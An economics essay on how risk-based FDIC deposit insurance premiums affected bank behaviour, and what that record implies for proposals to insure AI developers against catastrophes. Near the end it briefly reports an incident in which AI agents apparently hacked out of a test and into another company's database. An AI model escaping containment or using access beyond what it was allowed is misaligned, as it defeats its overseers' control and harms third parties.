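The 2006 reforms ended the zero rate, and since 2007 nearly all banks have paid a premium that varies with their risk. In 2007 and 2008, banks in Risk Category I, the successor to 1A, paid between 5 and 7 basis points, so a well-rated construction lender that would later fail paid at most 2 basis points more than the safest bank. From April 2011 to June 2016, small banks in this category paid between 5 and 9 basis points, and those in the three riskier categories paid 14, 23 or 35.

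The FDIC then abolished the categories for small banks, those with less than $10 billion of assets. One formula now sets the rate for all of them, so a bank whose capital or supervisory rating gets worse pays somewhat more instead of jumping to a much higher rate (ABA Banking Journal, *FDIC Issues Final Rule on Small Bank Deposit Insurance*, 2016). For established small banks, the formula produces rates between 5 and 32 basis points, according to Summers, a risk specialist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City.

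In June 2026 the FDIC proposed lowering that range to between 3 and 30 basis points. This would undo a 2-point increase that its *Amended Restoration Plan and Notice of Proposed Rulemaking on Assessments* had proposed for 2023 to rebuild the insurance fund. Changes like these move every small bank's rate by the same amount, so the gap between the lowest and highest rates stays at 27 points, the same as from 1996 to 2006. A bank therefore saves no more than before by becoming safer.

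### A charge on nearly every dollar

The Dodd-Frank Act widened the assessment base from deposits to almost all of a bank's liabilities, starting in April 2011.

In particular, the change reduced the profit banks could make by borrowing money overnight and keeping it at the Federal Reserve. Banks hold some of their cash, known as reserves, in accounts there, and the Federal Reserve has paid interest on them since 2008. Some other institutions, such as government-sponsored enterprises, can't earn that interest, so they are willing to lend to banks overnight at a lower rate. These loans are called federal funds. The bank keeps the difference between the two rates.

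Suppose a bank borrows $100 million at 12 basis points and holds it as reserves that earn 25. Before April 2011, it made $130,000 a year. Under the new base, a premium of 6 basis points takes $60,000 of that, or nearly half. If the bank instead made $100 million of loans that earned 1 percent after all other costs, the premium would take 6 percent of its $1 million profit. Kim and Rezende (2019), in *Deposit Insurance Premiums and Arbitrage*, put the profit on the reserves trade at between 5 and 10 basis points after the premium for most of 2011 to 2016.

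Under the wider assessment base, another $1 million of reserves adds as much to a bank's premium as another $1 million of construction loans, unless the loans also raise the bank's premium rate. The wider base therefore discourages safe assets with thin margins far more than it discourages risky loans.

Kreicher, McCauley and McGuire (2013) studied how the change in the assessment base affected money markets and banks' balance sheets. Banegas and Tase (2017) examined its effect on banks' demand for reserves and their trading in federal funds. The change suits such studies because it made overnight borrowing more expensive on a known date, and most foreign banks in the United States don't pay FDIC premiums, so they can serve as a comparison group. But researchers can learn little from it about risk pricing, because the new base applied to safe and risky banks alike. The FDIC also revised its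 rates on the same date, so a bank's total premium could fall even as the cost of overnight borrowing rose.

### Using the minimum rate to isolate the premium

Riskier banks pay higher premiums, but they also behave differently for other reasons, so comparing banks that pay different premiums does not isolate the effect of the premiums. Kim and Rezende used the 2011 to 2016 premium schedule to avoid this problem.

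For each small bank in Risk Category I, the FDIC calculated a score in basis points from financial ratios, such as capital and late loans, and from examiners' ratings. The score was a straight-line function of these measures. The bank paid a rate equal to its score, with a floor and a ceiling:

Rate = score, but at least 5 and at most 9

The floor creates a kink, which four hypothetical banks illustrate:

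| Bank | Score | Rate paid |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4.6 | 5.0 |
| B | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| C | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| D | 5.4 | 5.4 |

Bank B is slightly riskier than A, and D is riskier than C by the same amount. But B pays the same as A, while D pays more than C. If riskier banks hold fewer reserves for reasons unrelated to premiums, reserves should fall about as much from C to D as from A to B. If they fall faster from C to D, the premium is the likely cause, because nothing else about banks should change abruptly at a score of 5. This gives the estimate:

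Effect of 1 basis point = slope of the outcome just above 5 − slope just below 5

Economists call this a regression kink design. Kim and Rezende applied it to quarterly data on commercial banks with assets between $100 million and $5 billion, excluding banks less than about five years old. Their main estimate for reserves uses about 6,100 observations with scores within 0.72 points of the kink.

The method would fail if banks could precisely adjust their scores to fall just below 5. Kim and Rezende found no sign of this. The number of banks at each score changes smoothly across the kink, and so do the banks' average capital, late loans and profits. When they repeated the analysis as if the kink were at other scores between 2 and 8, they found no significant effects.

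### What one basis point changed

The outcomes in the 2019 draft were excess reserves, which are reserves beyond the legal requirement, and federal funds lent and borrowed.

| | Sample average | With a premium 1 point higher | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excess reserves | $5.6 million | $0.8 million | 45% to 99% lower |
| Federal funds lent | $3.7 million | $16.7 million | 2 to 20 times as much |
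| Federal funds borrowed | $0.4 million | No significant change | – |

The direction of the first two effects is more believable than the dollar amounts. Kim and Rezende estimated percentage changes, which they could do only for banks with a positive amount of reserves or lending. But they converted the lending result to dollars using an average of $3.7 million, which includes banks that lent nothing. Fewer than half of the observations show any lending, and those average about $7.8 million.

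A full basis point also goes beyond the range of scores used for the estimates. For a tenth of a point, the same estimates imply about 17 percent less in excess reserves and 16 percent more lending. Even these are large responses to a cost of $5,000 a year for a bank with a base of $500 million. Kim and Rezende defend the size of the reserves effect by noting that it is less than a fifth of the standard deviation across banks. This comparison is not very reassuring, because a few banks with very large reserves can account for much of that variation.

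The effect on lending is also more robust than the effect on reserves. It remained statistically significant when Kim and Rezende dropped the observations closest to the kink, and under all four methods they used to choose the range of scores. The effect on reserves lost significance when they dropped observations within 0.02 points of the kink, and under one of the four methods.

### Why the shift adds risk

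Reserves carry no credit risk, and a bank can use them immediately. If it lends them to another bank, it may not be repaid, and it can't use the money in the meantime. Its premium would hardly reflect the added credit risk and lower liquidity, because the loan leaves its capital, total assets and late loans unchanged.

It is less obvious why a higher premium would cause the swap. The reserves trade can't be the main reason, since small banks rarely borrow federal funds. The swap also doesn't reduce the premium, because interbank loans are in the assessment base too. Even if a bank got rid of $4.8 million of reserves, it would save only $480 a year for each basis point of its premium rate.

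The published version, *Deposit Insurance Premiums and Bank Risk* (Kim and Rezende 2023), reports effects in the same two directions but explains them differently: premiums narrow banks' profit margins, so banks "search for yield". Shoukry found that thrifts did this when they paid higher premiums in 1995 and 1996. For a bank with a base of $500 million, one basis point costs $50,000 a year, which is a more plausible reason to act than $480. However, the 2019 draft shows that the average rate on federal funds was usually below the rate the Federal Reserve paid on reserves, so lending to other banks would have raised income only for a bank that got better terms than the average lender.

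The added risk looks modest. For a bank with $500 million of assets, another $13 million of interbank loans equals 2.6 percent of its assets, and overnight loans to other banks are normally far safer than loans to builders. Kim and Rezende don't show that the shift caused any bank to fail.

### Premiums and lending in the financial crisis

Bank failures drained the insurance fund in 2008, and the FDIC raised every bank's rate by 7 basis points from January 1, 2009. The safest banks' rates rose from 5–7 basis points to 12–14. In *The Procyclicality of FDIC Deposit Insurance Premiums*, an FDIC working paper revised in 2023, Hess and Rhee (2022) estimated how the increase affected lending. They were testing whether premiums are procyclical, meaning they make booms and recessions more extreme.

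The increase was large relative to banks' profits. Premiums were less than 5 percent of banks' net income before the crisis and rose to nearly 14 percent during it, partly because income fell. Zions, a large regional banking company, paid an average of $74 million a year in premiums in the three years when it lost money, twice as much as in its profitable years.

Lending was falling in early 2009 anyway, so Hess and Rhee needed a group that faced the same recession without the same increase in premiums. They chose credit unions, which are nonprofit institutions that take deposits and compete with banks for many of the same customers. Credit unions have a separate federal insurer, which rarely charges premiums. The basic comparison is:

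Effect = change in banks' lending growth − change in credit unions' lending growth

Hess and Rhee compared 8,151 banks with 5,534 credit unions from 2009 to 2011. If lending growth fell by 3 percentage points at banks and by 1 point at credit unions, for example, they would attribute the 2-point difference to the premium. They also used the FDIC's confidential risk ratings to adjust for premium increases that resulted from a bank becoming riskier.

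They found that growth in bank lending dropped 1.6 percent in the quarter after a 7-basis-point increase in premium rates. The drop was 2 percent at banks with less than $100 million of assets, which depend more on deposits, and insignificant at banks with more than $10 billion. When the FDIC lowered premium rates by 5 to 10 basis points in 2011, lending growth rose by 0.3 percent.

Credit unions are an imperfect comparison group. They mostly make consumer loans, whereas many small banks had lent heavily to property developers, whose projects were collapsing in early 2009. Hess and Rhee repeated the analysis with only the smallest institutions, and again after weighting the sample so that banks and credit unions had similar size, leverage and loans. The results held both times, which supports the comparison, but weighting works poorly if few credit unions resemble a troubled construction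 lender. The adjustment for risk ratings is also incomplete, because many ratings were still out of date in early 2009.

Credit unions also paid some premiums. Their insurer collected $727 million in 2009 and $930 million in 2010, and Hess and Rhee also used these charges to test how lenders respond.

The estimated 1.6 percent drop in lending also seems too large for the cost of the higher premiums. In 2009 banks still paid premiums on deposits, so making fewer loans didn't reduce a bank's premiums unless its deposits also fell, and Hess and Rhee found no consistent change in deposits. Higher premiums could still have reduced lending by using up capital. But the FDIC projected that a special 5-point charge later in 2009 would lower banks' capital by only about 0.2 percent. At that rate, a year of the 7-point increase would lower it by about 0.3 percent. A bank that cut its loans by the same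 percentage would cut them by far less than 1.6 percent, and would have a year to do it. The crisis itself probably caused some of the estimated drop.

Their result is also hard to reconcile with the search for yield. If higher premiums push banks to look for more income, they should lend more, as thrifts did in 1995. One possible explanation is that a bank with spare capital can respond to higher premiums by lending more, while a bank that has just suffered heavy losses has to protect its remaining capital. If so, the same increase in premiums could add risk in good years and restrict credit in bad ones.

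### Cutting a cost or becoming safer

These studies test how banks respond to owing more, not how they respond to the chance of owing less by becoming safer.

A bank could reasonably react to a basis point when deciding where to keep its cash and ignore it when deciding whether to finance a housing development. It can move money out of its reserve account in a day, but changing how it chooses borrowers takes much longer, and the reward is small and uncertain. Suppose a bank with an assessment base of $500 million had a score of 7 under the 2011 schedule. Lowering the score to 5 would have saved it $100,000 a year in premiums. If that meant giving up $50 million of construction loans that earned 1 percent after all costs, the bank would have lost $500,000 a year. Many of the loans would also have looked healthy, so giving them up might not have improved the score.

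Kim and Rezende's check for fine-tuning provides only weak evidence against deterrence. A bank with a score of 5.3 could save money by improving until it reached 5, but not by improving further. If many banks managed their risk to reduce their premiums, we would expect scores to cluster at 5, but they didn't. However, banks can't control late loans or examiners' ratings precisely, so their efforts might have spread them over a range of scores around 5, where many banks were anyway. Going from 5.3 to 5 also saved a bank with a base of $500 million only $15,000 a year.

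A better test would follow banks on either side of the kink for several years. A bank at 5.1 could save money by improving its score, but a bank at 4.9 could not, so banks just above 5 should have improved faster if the incentive worked. Kim and Rezende used the kink to study reserves and interbank lending instead. Shoukry's test of the steeper schedule comes closer to measuring deterrence, but its data are from the 1990s.

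Under the FDIC's 2026 proposal, large banks could lower their rates by up to 1 basis point by taking steps to share information that would make them easier to deal with if they failed (ABA Banking Journal, 2026). For a bank with an assessment base of $100 billion, that is worth $10 million a year. The bank would know in advance what it had to do and what it would save, so a single basis point might well be enough to change what it does. But the discount would reward preparing for failure, which can reduce the insurer's losses without making failure less likely.

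The same proposal would raise the asset limit for small-bank pricing from $10 billion to $30 billion. FDIC staff expect this to move 76 institutions to the small-bank formula. Comments were due by August 31, according to the law firm Orrick (2026). If the FDIC adopts the change, some of those banks will pay a different premium for the same risk, and researchers could compare them with banks whose formula stayed the same.

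## What does the bank record imply for premiums charged to AI developers?

Some researchers want the government to insure AI developers against catastrophes and to charge riskier developers more. The bank record suggests that such premiums could influence some of the developers' decisions, but a difference of a few basis points would be far too small to slow a leading company. If the government covered developers' losses and premiums rose only slightly with risk, developers could have less reason to be careful than they do now.

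### Proposals to insure AI developers

A company can't pay for a disaster that costs more than the company owns, so its owners have too little financial reason to prevent one. Lawyers call such a company "judgment-proof". Bank owners are in a similar position because they can leave their largest losses to the FDIC.

In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) proposes a mandatory federal program in which the government would pay the damages AI developers owed after a disaster. In return, developers would pay a fee for each large training run, the process that creates an AI model. The fee would depend on the run's "effective compute", the number of calculations adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms.

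A government agency would estimate how much harm various disasters would do, and a regular survey of experts, including the developers, would estimate how likely they are. In simplified form:

Fee = chance of a disaster × estimated harm, added up over all the disasters

The fee for a run with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 billion of harm would be $10 million. Trout wants the fee to make developers take more care and fund safety research, and would use the revenue to supplement their spending on that research.

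Developers would have a reason to understate the risk. To counter this, Trout proposes the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that rewards answers that are more common than the group predicted. If the group expected 20 percent of experts to put a risk above 1 percent, but 30 percent did, those who did would score well. Someone who expects most others to answer honestly then does best by answering honestly too, unless they have something else to gain from lying. A developer could gain a lower fee by lying, so the government could ignore each developer's answers when setting that developer's fee.

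The method might reveal what experts believe, but experts can all be wrong. FDIC staff had no fee to lower by understating risk when they reviewed construction lending around Atlanta in 2003, and they still misjudged the danger. Trout's sample survey question is also about the amount of compute, not a particular developer, so two developers with equally large models would pay the same even if one was much more careful. Trout criticizes the federal fees for nuclear plants on similar grounds, because they depended on a plant's maximum power and so gave operators no reason to run it more safely.

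Gabriel Weil, a law professor, would rely more on the courts. When an AI system caused a smaller accident that could have become a catastrophe, courts would add punitive damages for the larger risk. If the accident had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $100 billion of harm, the extra damages would be $100 million. Trout objects that courts would estimate such risks inconsistently and that developers might consider good lawyers a more reliable investment than safety measures. In *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024) also recommend changes to liability law, including lighter rules for demonstrably safer technologies. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Weil and Arnold (2025) warn that insurance won't make companies bear the cost of the harm they do unless the law makes them liable for it.

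Several later proposals would use private money to cover losses before the government's. Stetler (2025), in *Reinsuring AI*, suggests compulsory private insurance, then an industry pool, then federal reinsurance for the most extreme losses. The model is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which covers nuclear accidents. Insurers pay roughly the first $500 million and nuclear operators jointly pay about the next $13 billion, with the government as the backstop. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, favour a similar structure for AI. They note that the government could demand security measures, transparency and premiums in return for its backing.

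*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends that Congress prepare a similar backstop but first collect data on AI incidents. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) instead proposes selling catastrophe bonds to private investors, who would lose their money if a specified disaster occurred. Developers would pay the investors 10 to 14 percent a year, including a surcharge based on a public index of each developer's safety practices.

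*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) proposes requiring a few leading developers to buy at least $2 billion of cover for specific catastrophes, preferably from a mutual, an insurer that they would own together. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance, and so has a business interest in the idea.

Federal indemnity looks unlikely for now. Pringle (2026), in *If AI is going to destroy humanity*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent refused in September 2026 to give AI companies a "liability shield". The administration prefers to rely on existing liability law. But according to Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, it is unclear whether that law holds developers responsible when their models contribute to harm. Even if a developer paid for its indemnity, critics could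 still object that the public bears the worst losses while the company keeps the profits. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) raises this concern about state-backed compensation in general.

### Would the same pressures narrow the premiums?

Three factors did most to narrow the differences between banks' premiums: the need to refill the insurance fund, the reluctance to burden weak banks and, from 1996, the ban on charging the best-rated banks.

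An insurance program for AI developers would not begin with a depleted fund, so it could charge safe developers little from the start. But if the fund later filled up, developers could argue that they had paid enough. For example, if five developers each paid a 2 percent annual premium on $10 billion of cover, after ten years without a disaster the fund would hold $10 billion before interest, enough to pay one full claim. Trout's 2024 proposal mostly avoids this objection because the fees pay for research instead of building up a fund.

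Concern for weak payers should also matter less for AI developers. The riskiest banks were often the least able to pay, but an AI developer can be both dangerous to the public and financially strong. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September 2026 (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Smaller developers are a harder case, though Trout suggests that the insurance cover they have to buy could depend on the scale of their activities.

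However, governments may have another reason to keep fees low. CSIS treats AI insurance as industrial policy and contrasts the US market's retreat with China's use of insurance to speed up AI adoption. A government that shares this view might be reluctant to charge its leading developers much, even though they could easily pay.

A ban on charging the best-rated developers seems quite possible. Many years would probably pass without a claim, and with only a handful of companies, all of them could qualify for the top rating. Trout wants the program to have an expiry date or to shift more responsibility to developers over time. That would prevent it from outliving its purpose, but each renewal would be an opportunity to lobby for lower fees. A legal minimum charge that applied regardless of the fund's size would offer some protection.

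A guarantee can encourage risk even in years when nobody claims on it. CSIS argues that its backstop would cost nothing if optimists about the insurance market are right, because it would never be triggered. That is true of payouts but leaves out the added risk. Trout and colleagues describe federal terrorism insurance as a subsidy and cite evidence that it has created moral hazard.

### How AI developers differ from banks

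The FDIC could estimate a failure rate for each premium category because it had thousands of banks and many failures. AI Frontiers' example has only five major developers. If each had a 1 percent chance per year of causing a covered disaster, we would expect one disaster about every 20 years. Over 20 years, a developer with a 1 percent annual risk would cause 0.2 disasters on average and one with a 2 percent risk would cause 0.4, so an insurer could not tell from their records which was safer.

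There are few enough AI developers to study each one closely. Insurers can also estimate losses from events that have never happened. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) points out that the Treasury describes an imaginary terrorist attack each year and asks insurers what it would cost them, and proposes the same exercise for AI. This would help more with estimating the size of losses than their likelihood, and a risk-based premium needs both.

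The losses could also be much larger and arrive all at once. Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the models behind more than 80 percent of deployments, so one fault could harm thousands of businesses. They estimate that a catastrophe with about $100 billion of direct damage could cost several trillion dollars in lost output if it set off an economic slowdown. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Anthropic told prospective investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". No fund could compensate for human extinction, so a fee for that risk would only be a tax meant to discourage developers from taking it.

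An AI program would also differ from the bank program by introducing the guarantee and the premium together. Deposit insurance already existed in 1993, so charging riskier banks 8 basis points more could only add to the price they paid for risk. If the AI premium hardly varied with risk, the guarantee could remove more deterrence than the premium added.

### An illustration with $10 billion of cover

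Suppose the government sold each leading developer $10 billion of cover, using the FDIC's 1993 range of premiums. The riskiest developer would pay 8 basis points more than the safest, or $8 million a year. For comparison, Anthropic's revenue averaged about $7.7 million an hour in the third quarter of 2026, when it totaled $16.95 billion (MarketWatch, *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge*, 2026).

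| Difference in premium | Annual cost on $10 billion of cover | Time Anthropic took to earn this in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 3 basis points | $3 million | 23 minutes |
| 8 basis points | $8 million | 1 hour |
| 27 basis points | $27 million | 3.5 hours |
| 100 basis points | $100 million | 13 hours |
| 800 basis points | $800 million | 4.3 days |

Profit is a fairer comparison than revenue. Nolan reports that Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million that quarter but had an adjusted operating margin of 15 percent, which excludes stock-based pay and some charitable charges. At that margin it would earn about $10 billion a year, and $8 million would be less than a tenth of 1 percent of those earnings. Shoukry's results imply that the same 8 basis points would have cost a thrift in 1995 about 8 percent of its profits.

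A premium difference of a few basis points matters less to an AI developer than to a bank, mainly because the cover is small compared with the company. A bank paid premiums on most of its balance sheet, while $10 billion of cover is less than two months of Anthropic's revenue. To take 8 percent of Anthropic's adjusted profit, the difference in premiums would have to be about 8 percent of the cover. Trout's 2025 article gives 6 to 10 percent as the likely *total* price of a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover, so a difference that large would be hard to fit into any ordinary premium schedule.

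The gain from taking a risk could easily exceed $8 million. If skipping some safety tests let Anthropic release a model sooner and raised its revenue by 1 percent for one quarter, it would take in another $170 million. Even at a 15 percent margin, it would keep about $25 million.

The same numbers show how government cover could weaken deterrence. Suppose the shortcut raises the chance of a $10 billion disaster by 1 percentage point a year. Without cover, a developer that is fully liable and able to pay would expect to lose an extra $100 million a year. With cover and an 8-basis-point surcharge, it would expect to pay an extra $8 million a year, so the program would remove 92 percent of the financial deterrent.

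This problem is smaller for disasters that would bankrupt the developer anyway, because liability does little to deter a developer from risking losses beyond what it can pay. That is a good reason for government cover to begin only after the developer and the industry have paid a lot.

### When a small difference could be enough

A small saving on premiums can still pay for a cheap precaution. Small banks seem to have moved cash in response to a single basis point, since keeping it at the Federal Reserve earned them little. If an outside security test cost $2 million and lowered a developer's premium by $8 million, the developer would have good reason to buy it. A lower premium could also justify better incident reports or tighter control of who can access a model. A small fee difference can therefore encourage specific safeguards that an insurer can check, but it is unlikely to persuade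 a company to delay its most important product.

A public rating might also matter more than the premium. If a bad rating led lenders to charge a developer one more basis point on $100 billion of debt, the developer would pay an extra $10 million a year. AI Frontiers suggests that each developer might spend about the same amount per year in total on catastrophe bonds, and the surcharge for poor safety would be only part of that. The bonds' main benefit might therefore be the audits and disclosures that investors would demand.

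Even a large fee does little to discourage a risky choice if it doesn't depend on that choice, as Prescott argued about banks. Pringle describes an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked their way out of a test and into the database of Hugging Face, another AI company. A fee based on compute would have been the same however well OpenAI had contained the test. Trout accepts in a 2025 article that insurers may have to rely on such crude measures, but argues that doing so could still be useful. A charge based on scale can lead developers to do less of a risky activity, even if it doesn't make them more careful.

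Developers would also look for ways to avoid the charge, as thrifts did in 1995 when they shifted or sold deposits to escape higher premiums. If a program covered only training runs above a certain size, some developers might keep their runs just below that size.

### What could supplement a fee

Audits would let an insurer base premiums on how careful a developer is as well as on its scale, but they would have to be frequent. Annual examinations often left banks' ratings out of date. Trout and colleagues report that the length of task AI agents can complete on their own doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, it would grow eightfold between annual audits.

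Who chooses the auditor also matters. CSIS wants governments to license independent organizations to verify AI systems. Fathom, the nonprofit that developed this idea, sponsored the CSIS research. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that these organizations would lose nothing if their verdicts were wrong, whereas an insurer that has to pay claims needs to get the risk right. This argument is strong when the insurer would bear the losses itself, but weaker for a catastrophe in which the government would pay almost everything.

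Conditions of cover can work even when nobody can calculate a precise premium. Trout notes in a 2025 article that cyber insurers already require some customers to use multi-factor authentication (logging in with more than a password). If the law made insurance compulsory, a developer that refused a condition might be unable to train or release its next model. That would probably hurt the developer far more than a surcharge, just as limits on growth probably hurt weak banks more than their premiums did. But insurers have to know which safeguards work, or developers can end up meeting conditions that do little to reduce risk.

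Making developers pay the first part of any loss has a different advantage, which is that it uses what they know about their own risks. Suppose a developer had to pay the first $1 billion. A shortcut that raised the chance of such a loss by 1 percentage point a year would have an expected cost of $10 million a year, more than the whole 8-basis-point range, even if no insurer noticed it. The amount seems collectable, since Anthropic has agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement, according to CSIS. Weil's punitive damages would similarly charge developers after accidents they can survive. Neither measure works well on managers who are convinced that nothing will go wrong, whereas a premium at least costs them money before the disaster.

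Developers could share the cost of larger losses. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a plan to make them jointly responsible for damages that one of them couldn't pay, which would give them a reason to watch each other. Trout, Kvist and Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, argue that a mutual insurer could enforce standards and have its members review each other's incidents. But sharing losses also weakens each developer's incentive to avoid them. If five members split a loss equally, the one that caused it pays only a fifth, so the arrangement depends on the other four being able and willing to prevent the loss.
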